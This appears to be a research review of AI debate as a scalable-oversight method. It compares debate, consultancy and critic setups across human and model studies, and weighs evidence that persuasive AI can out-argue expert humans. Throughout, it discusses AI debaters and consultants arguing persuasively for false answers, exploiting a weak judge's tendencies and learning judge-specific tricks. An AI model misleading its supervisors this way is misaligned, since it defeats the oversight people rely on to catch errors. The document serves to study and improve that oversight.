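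Steel also warns that acting on a finding can change the conditions that made it true. He cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained, including the poor villagers who worked for wages. Then landowners found that two crops required faster harvesting, so they rented machines and hired fewer people. Similarly, debate verdicts may be accurate for debaters as they are now, but training on those verdicts would change the debaters by pushing them towards whatever persuades the judge.

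### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Even the weakest conclusion, that debate helped on this task, depends on the baseline. A second debater gives the judge a case for the other answer and replies to the first debater's claims. Michael and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effects of these two contributions. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated them using double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither expert sees what the other has written. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from the replies. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later paper on oversight, double consultancy was the strongest baseline Arnesen and colleagues tried. This suggests that judges benefit from reading both cases even when the experts don't reply to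 each other.

Another objection, from Kenton and colleagues, is that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Most people who use an AI model expect it to be right more often than that, but their situation is otherwise much like the judge's. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer as taking part in a kind of consultancy.

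The study's own figures show how much the even split matters. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants and about 88% of the time with honest ones. If the consultant is honest in a share *h* of sessions, the judge's expected accuracy is:

0.88*h* + 0.60(1 − *h*)

The table compares this with a judge who simply agrees with whatever the consultant argues (own calculations).

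| Share of sessions with an honest consultant | Judge who questions the consultant | Judge who always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 75% |
| 86% | 84% | 86% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |

Judges in consultancy are as accurate as judges were in debate (84%) when the consultant is honest about 86% of the time, and slightly more accurate when that rises to 90%.

This calculation assumes that the 96 sessions behind the 88% were evenly split and that judges would behave as they did in the study. If the sessions divided 52 to 44 in either direction, the figure would still be between about 86% and 90%. The second assumption is shakier, because judges who knew that a consultant was honest 90% of the time would trust it more, and would accept more of its true answers and more of its false ones.

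Michael and colleagues chose the even split as a worst case, because they expect models to mislead people more often and less detectably as the models get better at arguing. They also wanted judges to start at 50–50 in both procedures. One of the debate experimenters defended the even split at more length in a discussion of Fabien Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024), which criticised it. The experimenter said the aim was to measure how much a judge learns from each procedure, which is hard to see when the judge can be right 90% of the time by always agreeing with the consultant. The experimenter did not think anyone would want to use a consultant with even odds of being right in practice, but added that people would concentrate their supervision on the cases where a model goes wrong, which would bring the odds back towards even.

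This defence justifies using consultancy for measurement, but it does not show that a developer whose model is usually right would gain by switching to debate.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. At the rates in the study, a judge who questions it with no opposing debater would accept 4 of the 10 wrong answers and reject about 11 of the 90 right ones. In a debate, if judges are equally accurate whichever side the system takes, the judge would accept only 1 or 2 of the wrong answers but reject about 14 of the right ones (own calculation). The total number of mistakes is nearly the same, but for training, accepting a wrong answer is probably worse because it rewards the system for misleading the judge.

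Roger's alternative is to let the consultant choose which answer to defend and train it to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend, even a deceptive model will get more reward by choosing them. After training, people can use the answer it picks. Roger argues that this can work better than debate when the judge is unreliable. He imagines a judge who understands only quotes in Spanish, and an expert who does not know this. In a debate, the judge has to guess whenever the decisive quote is in another language. An expert who chooses which side to defend does best by always defending the truth, because the judge might understand the quote.

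In the same discussion, another researcher objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on whether anyone answers it. For example, a lone expert could give a non-mathematician a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, and an equally plausible one that it is irrational. The non-mathematician might accept either, but could tell which was better after seeing someone attack both. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, and said only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

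Kenton and colleagues ran a version of the comparison without any training. They reused the AI consultancies in which the consultant had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. On tasks with a hidden text, the consultant's choice was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with such a consultant than with debate. But when the chosen answer was wrong, judges noticed far more often in debate. They were also worse at catching a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer than one that had been assigned it, perhaps because the questions a model gets wrong are harder. If human consultants are similar, the 60% in the calculation above is too high for an adviser who is usually right, and the judge would accept more than 4 of its 10 wrong answers.

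## Whether a hidden text can stand in for superior ability

Suppose two structural engineers disagree about whether an old footbridge can carry a delivery van, and a third person has to decide who is right. If that person is also a structural engineer but hasn't seen the drawings, one page may be enough, because she can read off the thickness of the girders and calculate the answer. If it's the shopkeeper who ordered the van, he could study every drawing and calculation for a week and still not know whether the bridge will hold.

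The engineer has an information gap and the shopkeeper has a capability gap, so they need different things from a debate. The engineer needs someone to show her the right page, and when two experts oppose each other, one of them has a reason to do so. The shopkeeper already has the page but needs an argument in steps small enough for him to check, such as a column of loads in which one expert has counted the handrail twice. Some disputes can be settled by checking a step like that, but others depend on a feel for rusted steel that took an expert twenty years to acquire.

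The two gaps are not sharply distinct, because the shopkeeper could learn enough engineering to follow the calculations. But nobody can close his gap during a debate by quoting from a drawing.

### What the hidden-passage design gives the judge

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge was like the engineer without the drawings. Debaters and judges came from the same small group, so the debaters as a group were no cleverer than the judges. The stories were in ordinary English, so once a debater had quoted the right passage, the judge could understand it without help. In the debate about the Soviet agent Pashkov, for example, the judge could see what the planted invoice implied.

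The judge also knew that the quotes were genuine. Genuine evidence helps less when the judge is less capable than the debaters. If a debater showed the shopkeeper a certified line from the drawings giving the grade of steel, the shopkeeper would know that the line was real but not which side it favoured.

A dishonest debater therefore has to hide a passage or explain it away when the judge has not read the story, but can show all the evidence to a judge who cannot follow the subject.

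### The case for a hidden text

Supervisors of AI systems will lack information as well as ability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists summarizing long documents and coding agents' records among the tasks for which developers most need methods like debate. A coding agent that works for hours leaves a record that its supervisor may be able to understand line by line but will never read in full. The hidden story is a fair model of that situation, except that the story is shorter.

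A hidden story also makes the result easy to interpret. The judges knew nothing about the stories, so any accuracy above 50% came from the procedure or from luck. When judges can see the whole problem, they may already know the answer, so the experimenter has to find out how well they would have done alone.

Hidden stories also stay useful as a test for longer. Each new story gives the debaters information the judge lacks, however well the judge reasons, whereas tests of ability become too easy as models improve. When Elasky and colleagues looked for code and logic problems to test debate on, their models had already reached the highest score the answer keys allowed on four of the candidate sets.

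### The case against it

Kenton and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments used AI judges, called this limit on the judge artificial. They expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. An experiment in which the judge lacks only a text can't show whether debate helps a judge overcome those differences. This matters because theorists value debate largely for the possibility that a limited judge could use it to check a computation it could never carry out.

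One critic of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used the same stories, made a similar complaint about its abstract. The design seems to assume that AI systems and their judges are equally clever and differ only in what they know. The critic thought this might be true of future systems but was far from certain, and understood that debate had failed in several other settings. On that view, the researchers had found a case where debate works, which is a weaker result than choosing an interesting task and finding that debate works on it. The critic proposed physics questions as a more natural test, with a weaker model as the judge and that model's attempt to solve the problem alone as the baseline.

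Debate over hidden stories may also help because it shows the judge evidence they couldn't otherwise see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can read the passage. They infer that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from checking claims better. This fits the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which only the excerpts helped.

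Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know. They added that on some questions the best strategy for both sides might produce arguments too complex for the judge, ending in stalemate. This is unlikely with a short story, because a judge who read it would understand it as well as the debaters do.

The result on hidden stories still holds despite these objections, but it applies only to a gap in information. Researchers can test whether debate also helps with a gap in ability by letting the judge see everything.

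### Debates with nothing hidden

Akbir Khan and colleagues, who wrote the paper the critic had in mind, first gave the judge and debaters the same information and tried to raise the judge's accuracy above what it achieved alone. After a few weeks without success, they switched to hidden stories from QuALITY.

One of the researchers later gave several reasons for the failure. Models weaker than GPT-4 were poor judges whatever the researchers tried. When GPT-4 played both debater and judge, the transcript mostly added noise on questions GPT-4 could already answer. On questions it couldn't answer, the debaters were no better informed than the judge and had no valid argument to offer.

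The researcher did not consider these trials strong evidence against debate, and that seems right. As Kenton and colleagues observe, the results that Khan and colleagues published with equal information all used the same model as judge and debater, so the debaters had neither more information nor more ability than the judge. The researcher also said in advance that it would count against debate if stronger debaters could not improve a GPT-4 judge's performance on problems where they were much better than it.

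Kenton and colleagues ran a broader comparison with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Three of the tasks had a text that only the debaters could read. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and judges saw the same material. One set of very difficult science questions appeared in both groups, once with a hidden article that explained the answers and once without it.

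Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. On the tasks with a hidden text, it also beat having the judge answer alone, but did no better than giving the judge the text. On the other tasks, judges that were weaker than the debaters, but not too weak, gained little or nothing from debate over answering alone.

If debate beats consultancy but only equals direct answering, the consultant must have made the judge less accurate. This is unsurprising when the judge starts with a fair idea of the answer and the consultant argues against the truth half the time. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges could only have guessed without help, so both debate and consultancy made them more accurate. When the judge can see the problem, the same ten-point difference could mean only that debate reduced accuracy less than consultancy did. Experiments on capability gaps therefore need direct answering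 as a baseline, which is almost unnecessary when the story is hidden.

Kenton and colleagues said that strong evidence for debate would have been a clear win over direct answering, or a score as high as that of a judge who had read the text. They found neither, but remained optimistic. They suspect that developers' training methods have made models good at answering questions but given them little practice at judging debates. They also did not train the models to debate. Both points are reasonable, and the first implies that a better judge could benefit from the same transcripts.

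### Non-programmers as judges of code

The judges in those tests were language models. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt at New York University to create a large capability gap with human judges. The researchers recruited five people with no programming experience and showed each a short program, an input and two possible outputs. Language models acted as the experts in a debate or a consultancy, and the judge then had to decide which output the program would produce.

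The judges could see the whole program, so no quotation could settle the debate. They had a search engine instead of certified quotes, because without one a dishonest expert could have invented a false but consistent account of how the programming language works.

The researchers ran two pilots with ten debates and ten consultancies in each.

| Pilot | Experts | Questions | Right verdicts in debate | Right verdicts in consultancy |
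|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 Turbo | Easy | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Claude 3 Opus | Considerably harder | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On these figures, debate did slightly worse than consultancy (16 of 20 against 19 of 20, pooled), but the difference could be due to chance. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would turn up about one time in three (own calculation, treating the sessions as independent).

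The experiment was supposed to represent AI systems that can exploit a far better understanding of a subject than their judges have. If the hidden text gave people that advantage, a dishonest consultant arguing alone would often fool the judge. This rarely happened in the pilots, so the postmortem's author concluded that the setting was invalid and does not count the pilots as a negative result for debate.

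The transcripts support that conclusion. One consultant had to argue that a program for counting sentences that begin with "I" would count one in "Hello world". When questioned, it resorted to talk of an abstract logic and a metaphorical analysis. Another claimed that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if the instructions hinted at deception, so the researchers had to remove every such hint. On easy questions it sometimes changed sides and argued for the right answer. Harder questions reduced these refusals, but the model assigned the right answer also made more mistakes on them.

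The gap was also narrower than planned on the judges' side. One judge reported working through the computation by hand and arriving at one of the two answers. Someone who can do that can follow a short program, at least with some effort, even if they have never learned to program.

The author's test of validity would also reject an experiment in which debate loses because judges cope well with a single adviser, even though that would be a real finding. The test is safer when applied to sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, because those show directly whether the model can deceive. The first pilot had five such sessions, and the judge was right in all of them. The published averages for the second pilot imply that only two of the ten consultants argued for the wrong answer (own calculation). A judge who agreed with every consultant would have got eight right, so the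 nine correct verdicts are weak evidence of how well Claude 3 Opus could deceive. The refusals and blunders in that pilot's transcripts are better evidence.

The code debates therefore leave the question open. They do show that a test of this kind needs an expert who knows more than the judge and can also argue convincingly for something false.

### Weaker models with a critic

By 2026, models were strong enough for the test that Khan's colleague had described. Elasky and colleagues gave AI judges programming problems and grid-based visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judges could see everything the debaters could see.

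Their debates differ from those in the study at New York University. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer, then decides whether the solution is right. The baseline is the same but has no critic. No model has to defend an answer it considers wrong, so the baseline avoids the handicap of a consultant forced to lie half the time.

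The table shows how often debaters and judges solved the problems alone, and how much the judge's accuracy rose with a critic. The last column, from a review of transcripts, gives the share of correct debate verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Debaters alone | Judge alone | Gain in accuracy (points) | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
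| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +10.8 | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +10.9 | 100% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.6 | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.3 | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | +0.6 | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and accepting a wrong solution is more harmful in training than rejecting a correct one.

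A large difference in ability between debaters and judge does not by itself explain which judges gained. The last judge in the table was 13 points worse than its debaters at solving the problems and gained nothing, while the Qwen judge above it was less than 9 points worse and gained 7.6. Elasky and colleagues found that a judge gained only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's remarks as claims to check. The two judges that gained nothing mostly summarised what the critic had said. The OpenAI judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked solutions in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in no more than 31% with one.

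In all five pairings, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the results can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues warn that both may simply reflect how capable the models are.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 94 to 99% of cases. In these tests, a single objection was enough whenever the judge could use one, whereas Irving, Christiano and Amodei had hoped that a sequence of points and counterpoints would lead the judge to the decisive flaw in an argument.

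Elasky and colleagues later added competition mathematics, where they again found gains for some pairings, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. They report macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions and has a maximum of 1. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 with a full debate, 0.682 when the proposer defended its solution without a critic, and 0.750 when it was given only the solution. Debate undid the harm from one-sided persuasion but was no better than showing the judge the solution alone. Debate did help the stronger Qwen pairing, though by less than the main comparison, with an unopposed proposer, suggests. That pairing scored 0.690 with debate, 0.535 with an unopposed proposer, and 0.641 with the solution alone.

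It is also unclear how much the judges checked for themselves. Elasky and colleagues describe the successful judges in their paper as checking the critic's claims, but in the later report they say that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution. For the stronger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must come from harder questions, since those are the ones a good critic gets wrong. But a judge that mostly copies a better model will look accurate as long as that model is honest.

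Michael objected that without an opponent whose job is to win, the procedure was closer to grading with some assistance than to adversarial debate, and that research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version was not adversarial and said they intend to study both kinds. Their results so far show that a trustworthy critic can help a weaker judge with problems that the judge sees in full, but debate is meant to work when the judge can't be sure that either expert is trustworthy.

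### Experts who disagree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also had experts argue against each other, but gave weak judges graduate-level questions. They asked two strong models the same multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 that exactly one model answered correctly, so each expert started from its own opinion. They argue that a judge who lacks information is a poor stand-in for one who lacks ability, because a clever enough lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject.

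The researchers had each expert defend its first answer for five turns of debate. They propose an alternative, disagreement resolution, in which the experts look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the discussion. The researchers also tested double consultancy, in which the experts argue without seeing each other's work.

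| Procedure | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Most or all of debate's apparent 30-point gain in accuracy could come from narrowing the choice to the two experts' answers, one of which was always right. A judge who tossed a coin between them would score 50%. The debates therefore gave these judges, on average, no useful indication of which expert to believe. Double consultancy did better, which suggests that the exchange between the experts lowered accuracy for judges this weak. The judges were GPT-4o mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B. With stronger judges, the collaborative procedure lost its advantage and debate did slightly better.

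The more accurate expert in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, which is higher than the 62.1%. A judge who knew which expert was more accurate and always agreed with that expert would have beaten every procedure in the table.

Disagreement resolution is also a weak form of oversight, because the judge does very little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in a check, GPT-4o mini as judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally reliable, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both their procedure and debate. Their results support letting honest experts confer. They are also evidence that debate can fail completely when the judge is too weak to follow it, even if the judge can read all of the question and the arguments.

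### Capability gaps that remain untested

Researchers have tested debate with judges that are worse than the debaters at code, logic puzzles, mathematics and graduate-level science. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes debates between models of many strengths on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer falsely. Judges became more accurate as their general ability rose. Elasky and colleagues report that debate did better in that research than three other forms of oversight at a fixed difference in ability, but that success rates for all four fell as the supervised system became stronger. Ability need not matter in this way when the judge lacks only information, because a judge who already understands a quotation gains nothing from greater ability.

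These experiments support debate when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can check an objection once someone has raised it. Below that level of ability, the benefit shrinks or vanishes. Adults judging debates about short stories are well above that level, so the gain that Michael and colleagues measured doesn't show what happens when the judge can't follow the arguments.

Almost all of the evidence on capability gaps comes from AI judges, which may be poor substitutes for people. Elasky and colleagues' weaker judges made elementary arithmetic mistakes that a careful adult would avoid. In each of their pairings, the judge and debaters came from the same developer and may have shared blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used human judges and no hidden text, and debates between copies of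 Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But the questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and a page from an encyclopaedia would settle some of them, such as whether supersonic airliners ever existed. People without such a page have an information gap, and no certified quotes to help them. The "blind" judge in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) is in the same position and must rely on debaters to describe a picture.

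None of these experiments had people who lack a skill judge AI debaters that could lie well about it. The code debates were meant to do this but failed because they lacked a convincing liar. Nor did any of the experiments have leading specialists judge systems that surpass them, as supervisors of superhuman AI would have to do. Testing specialists this way requires questions whose answers become known only later, or that someone can verify by a method unavailable to the judge during the debate. The test with unskilled judges is easier to arrange. One suggestion from the code debates was to train models specifically to argue well for wrong answers. Non-programmers could then judge the same kind of program again.

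## Whether skilled human debaters can stand in for AI debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited competitive debaters because the language models of 2023 argued poorly, while future supervisors may face models that argue very well. They also ran the same sessions with GPT-4, which let them compare weaker experts with stronger ones. With people in place of GPT-4, judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. They took this as evidence that more skilled experts make debate work better and consultancy work worse.

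If that is right, it matters more than the ten-point gap between the two procedures. That gap was measured with students and could close as debaters improve. If it widens instead, debate becomes more useful as AI systems become harder to supervise in other ways.

### How strong the trend is

Neither change is statistically significant alone. The rise in debate has a p-value of about 0.2 and the fall in consultancy one of about 0.3. Since the argument is about how the gap between the procedures changes, the natural test combines the two:

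(84 − 78) − (74 − 80) = 12 points

The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate, is about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −4 to 28 points. If skill had no effect on the gap, a change at least this large in either direction would still turn up about one time in seven. A study with a good chance of detecting a true 12-point change would need nearly four times as many sessions. (All of these are own calculations from the published accuracies, treating sessions as independent.)

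The abstract presents the trend as a finding, although the results section reports no significant difference between the GPT-4 conditions and the human ones. The study also compared only two levels of skill, so it could not show whether accuracy keeps rising beyond the level of a good student debater.

Replacing people with GPT-4 also changed more than the level of skill. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for people. On a five-point scale, judges gave it 1.6 for engaging with its opponent's arguments and gave people 2.5. Even if all of these differences count as a lack of skill, finding the right passage and telling a convincing lie are different skills, and a developer might improve a model at one without improving it at the other.

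GPT-4's developers had also trained it to be helpful and honest, which, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, probably made it a worse liar than its general ability would suggest. In consultancy, judges were about 14 points more accurate with honest humans than with honest GPT-4, but 27 points less accurate with dishonest humans than with dishonest GPT-4 (own calculation). Judges' lower overall accuracy with human consultants therefore came entirely from sessions in which the consultant was lying. A version of GPT-4 without the honesty training might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount without being any better at reading or arguing.

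### Honest and dishonest skill

Debater skill covers two abilities that need not grow together. One is getting the judge to accept a true answer, and the other is getting the judge to accept a false one. Akbir Khan and colleagues measured them separately in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the Elo system that rates chess players. Each debater has one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If *C* is the first rating for the honest debater and *I* is the second rating for the opponent, the chance that the judge picks the correct answer is:

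1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400))

Accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings. The 84% accuracy in the human debates corresponds to a lead of about 288 points for the honest side. The table shows how that accuracy would change if debaters improved in different ways (own calculations).

| Improvement in debaters | Honest side's lead | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 288 | 84% |
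| Both abilities gain 200 points | 288 | 84% |
| Honest gains 200, dishonest gains 100 | 388 | 90% |
| Honest gains 100, dishonest gains 200 | 188 | 75% |

Debaters improve in every row after the first, but judges become more accurate in only one of those rows. Predicting how stronger AI debaters will affect judges' accuracy requires knowing which ability grows faster.

This also weakens an argument that Michael and colleagues drew from the judges' errors. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and the abstract says that such mistakes "should go away with increased skill". If they all did, the 11 debates in question would end correctly, and accuracy would rise from 84% to about 92%. But if the dishonest debaters also improved, and won just 11 of the 130 debates they had lost, the gain would disappear (own calculation).

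Practice doesn't eliminate the honest debater's mistakes either, because how much evidence is enough depends on the opponent. A passage that refutes a clumsy liar may not refute one who anticipated it and prepared an innocent explanation. The honest debater then needs a second passage and may fail to find it.

Michael and colleagues concede that the debaters may also have overlooked lies that would have won. The researchers wanted to approximate a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, so they told participants the correct answer after each debate to help them learn what worked. But with 154 debates among 19 people, each person argued the dishonest side only about eight times on average (own calculation), which left little room for trial and error.

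An AI system trained to win would go through far more trial and error than the students had. It might find strategies that no student thought of, and honest debaters might find replies to them. Michael and colleagues warn against experimenting only with models that have already learned to be honest. Successful lies might then first appear in much more capable systems, before honest debaters had practiced answering them.

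### AI debaters on the same task

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and kept the hidden stories, the two possible answers and the certified quotes. Debates lasted three rounds, and transcripts were limited to 900 words in either procedure. The main experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that each drafted 16 versions of an argument. A second model, which had not seen the story, chose the draft most likely to persuade a judge.

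| Judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the same difference that Michael and colleagues found in 2023 with human experts. The difference was statistically significant both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the experts (p = 0.048). In debate, being able to ask questions made no difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that the judges in the 2023 study did well because they could take part in the debate.

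Debate showed no benefit with GPT-4 in the 2023 study. Khan and colleagues found a benefit using a stronger model, better prompts and a choice among drafts, though their judges and format were different too. Because they observed this benefit with AI debaters, human debaters are needed only as a substitute for systems that argue better than GPT-4-Turbo, and the trend matters for those systems.

To measure the trend, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models. Some wrote several drafts and kept the most persuasive, and others revised their arguments after criticism. A tournament gave each debater a rating for persuasiveness. Each then debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

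The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Debaters were better at defending correct answers than wrong ones, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters, so *C* rose faster than *I* in the formula. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because they improved most at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues had inferred this pattern from two points, and here it was measured over a range of debaters.

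There are several reasons not to extrapolate this trend very far. The biggest differences in persuasiveness were between models, and the weaker models tended to invent quotes or repeat them. Improvement in this range largely meant quoting the story accurately, which helps the debater whose answer the story supports. Once both debaters quote well, further skill may help a debater defending the wrong answer just as much. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, notes that the direction of the trend is ambiguous among Khan's strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4. The trend also comes entirely from AI judges, since the human judges in the main test saw debaters of only one strength.

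These models also tended to avoid lying, as GPT-4 had, and often conceded when Khan and colleagues assigned them a wrong answer. Choosing a tempting wrong answer and changing the prompts both reduced the problem, but Khan and colleagues still say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

Another of their tests measured how much the arguments add to the quotes, which the human study had left open. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotes, less accurate when it saw both quotes and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. For this judge, the arguments mainly helped the side with the wrong answer. The human judges in Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment had also gained from excerpts but not from arguments.

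### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of 16 drafts makes a model more persuasive without training it. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a model to win debates. They started with an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and first trained it to imitate transcripts from the human study and from Khan's debates. The model then debated copies of itself. At each of its turns, it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. Training made the model more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in the answer the model was defending. This process never used the answer key.

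Each debater made an opening speech and one reply. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model trained to imitate human judges' verdicts. After training, the debater's chance of beating an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, a statistically significant gain (p < 0.000001).

The gain also held on harder questions, which the debater could not already answer. To identify these, Arnesen and colleagues let an early version of the debater choose which answer it would rather defend, and it chose the wrong one on 34% of the questions. Judges were less accurate on those questions (65.7%) than on the others (82.5%), but stronger debaters made them more accurate on both.

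Consultancy did not follow the 2023 pattern. Judge accuracy showed no clear change as Arnesen and colleagues' consultants became more convincing, whereas it fell in Khan and colleagues' study. The judges probably explain the difference. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with even untrained consultants 72% of the time, and Khan's untrained judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge out of this tendency. Greater skill therefore seems to make consultancy worse only when the judge trusts the consultant too readily. Many human judges may do so, since dishonest human consultants deceived people 40% of the time.

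Even the rising half of the trend may have little to do with debate itself. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), an interim report on the project, describes tests with 16 debaters of different strengths who each made a single speech. Accuracy rose with debater skill, as expected, but it rose almost identically in double consultancy, for which the experts had trained without an opponent. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two procedures (p = 0.38).

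Debaters who give only one speech each can't reply to each other, so samarnesen expected any benefit of debate to appear in longer exchanges. The later experiments with two speeches partly support this. Judges' accuracy rose clearly with skill only in debate, where it reached 77%, compared with 75% in double consultancy. But judges were just as accurate after one speech as after two, so the replies seem not to have improved accuracy.

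Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the opponent matters during training. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words as before training, while the trained consultant filled its second speech with quotes from its first. They also showed the speeches to an unmodified GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with this one (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks specific to one judge.

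These results fit a modest explanation of the trend, in which more skilled debaters give the judge better evidence for both answers and true answers usually have more evidence behind them, so neither side has to refute anything. This effect would be useful for supervision, but it is weaker than the one in Irving and colleagues' theory, in which an opponent exposes lies that the judge could not have caught.

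The experiment also provides little evidence about debaters who are more capable than their judge. The debaters were eight-billion-parameter models, far less capable than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, so their only advantage was that they could read the story. The result is direct evidence that training debaters to win can improve verdicts, but not that it still does so when the debaters are more capable than the judge.

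### AI persuaders and expert humans

Skilled people would better represent future AI debaters if they were at least as persuasive as current AI. They clearly were in 2023, but they no longer are, at least in text conversations with no limit on how much the AI can write.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. These debaters voted on which proposals everyone would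 argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

The elite debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI's lead was 5.6 points over the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and their one-point improvement was not statistically significant. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

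AI also outperformed professional fundraisers in a separate experiment, where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to one or the other. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The reason for AI's advantage matters for debate. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of such claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

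A debate can impose such limits on both sides. In the 2023 study, debaters had 750 characters per turn, or roughly 130 words, and could take as long as they needed to write them. Under rules like those, elite human debaters might still be a reasonable guide to how persuasive current AI is. This inference rests on conversations about policy and covers only the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested between October 2025 and May 2026. Debates with looser limits, or with no limit on the number of rounds, would give AI more room to use its speed.

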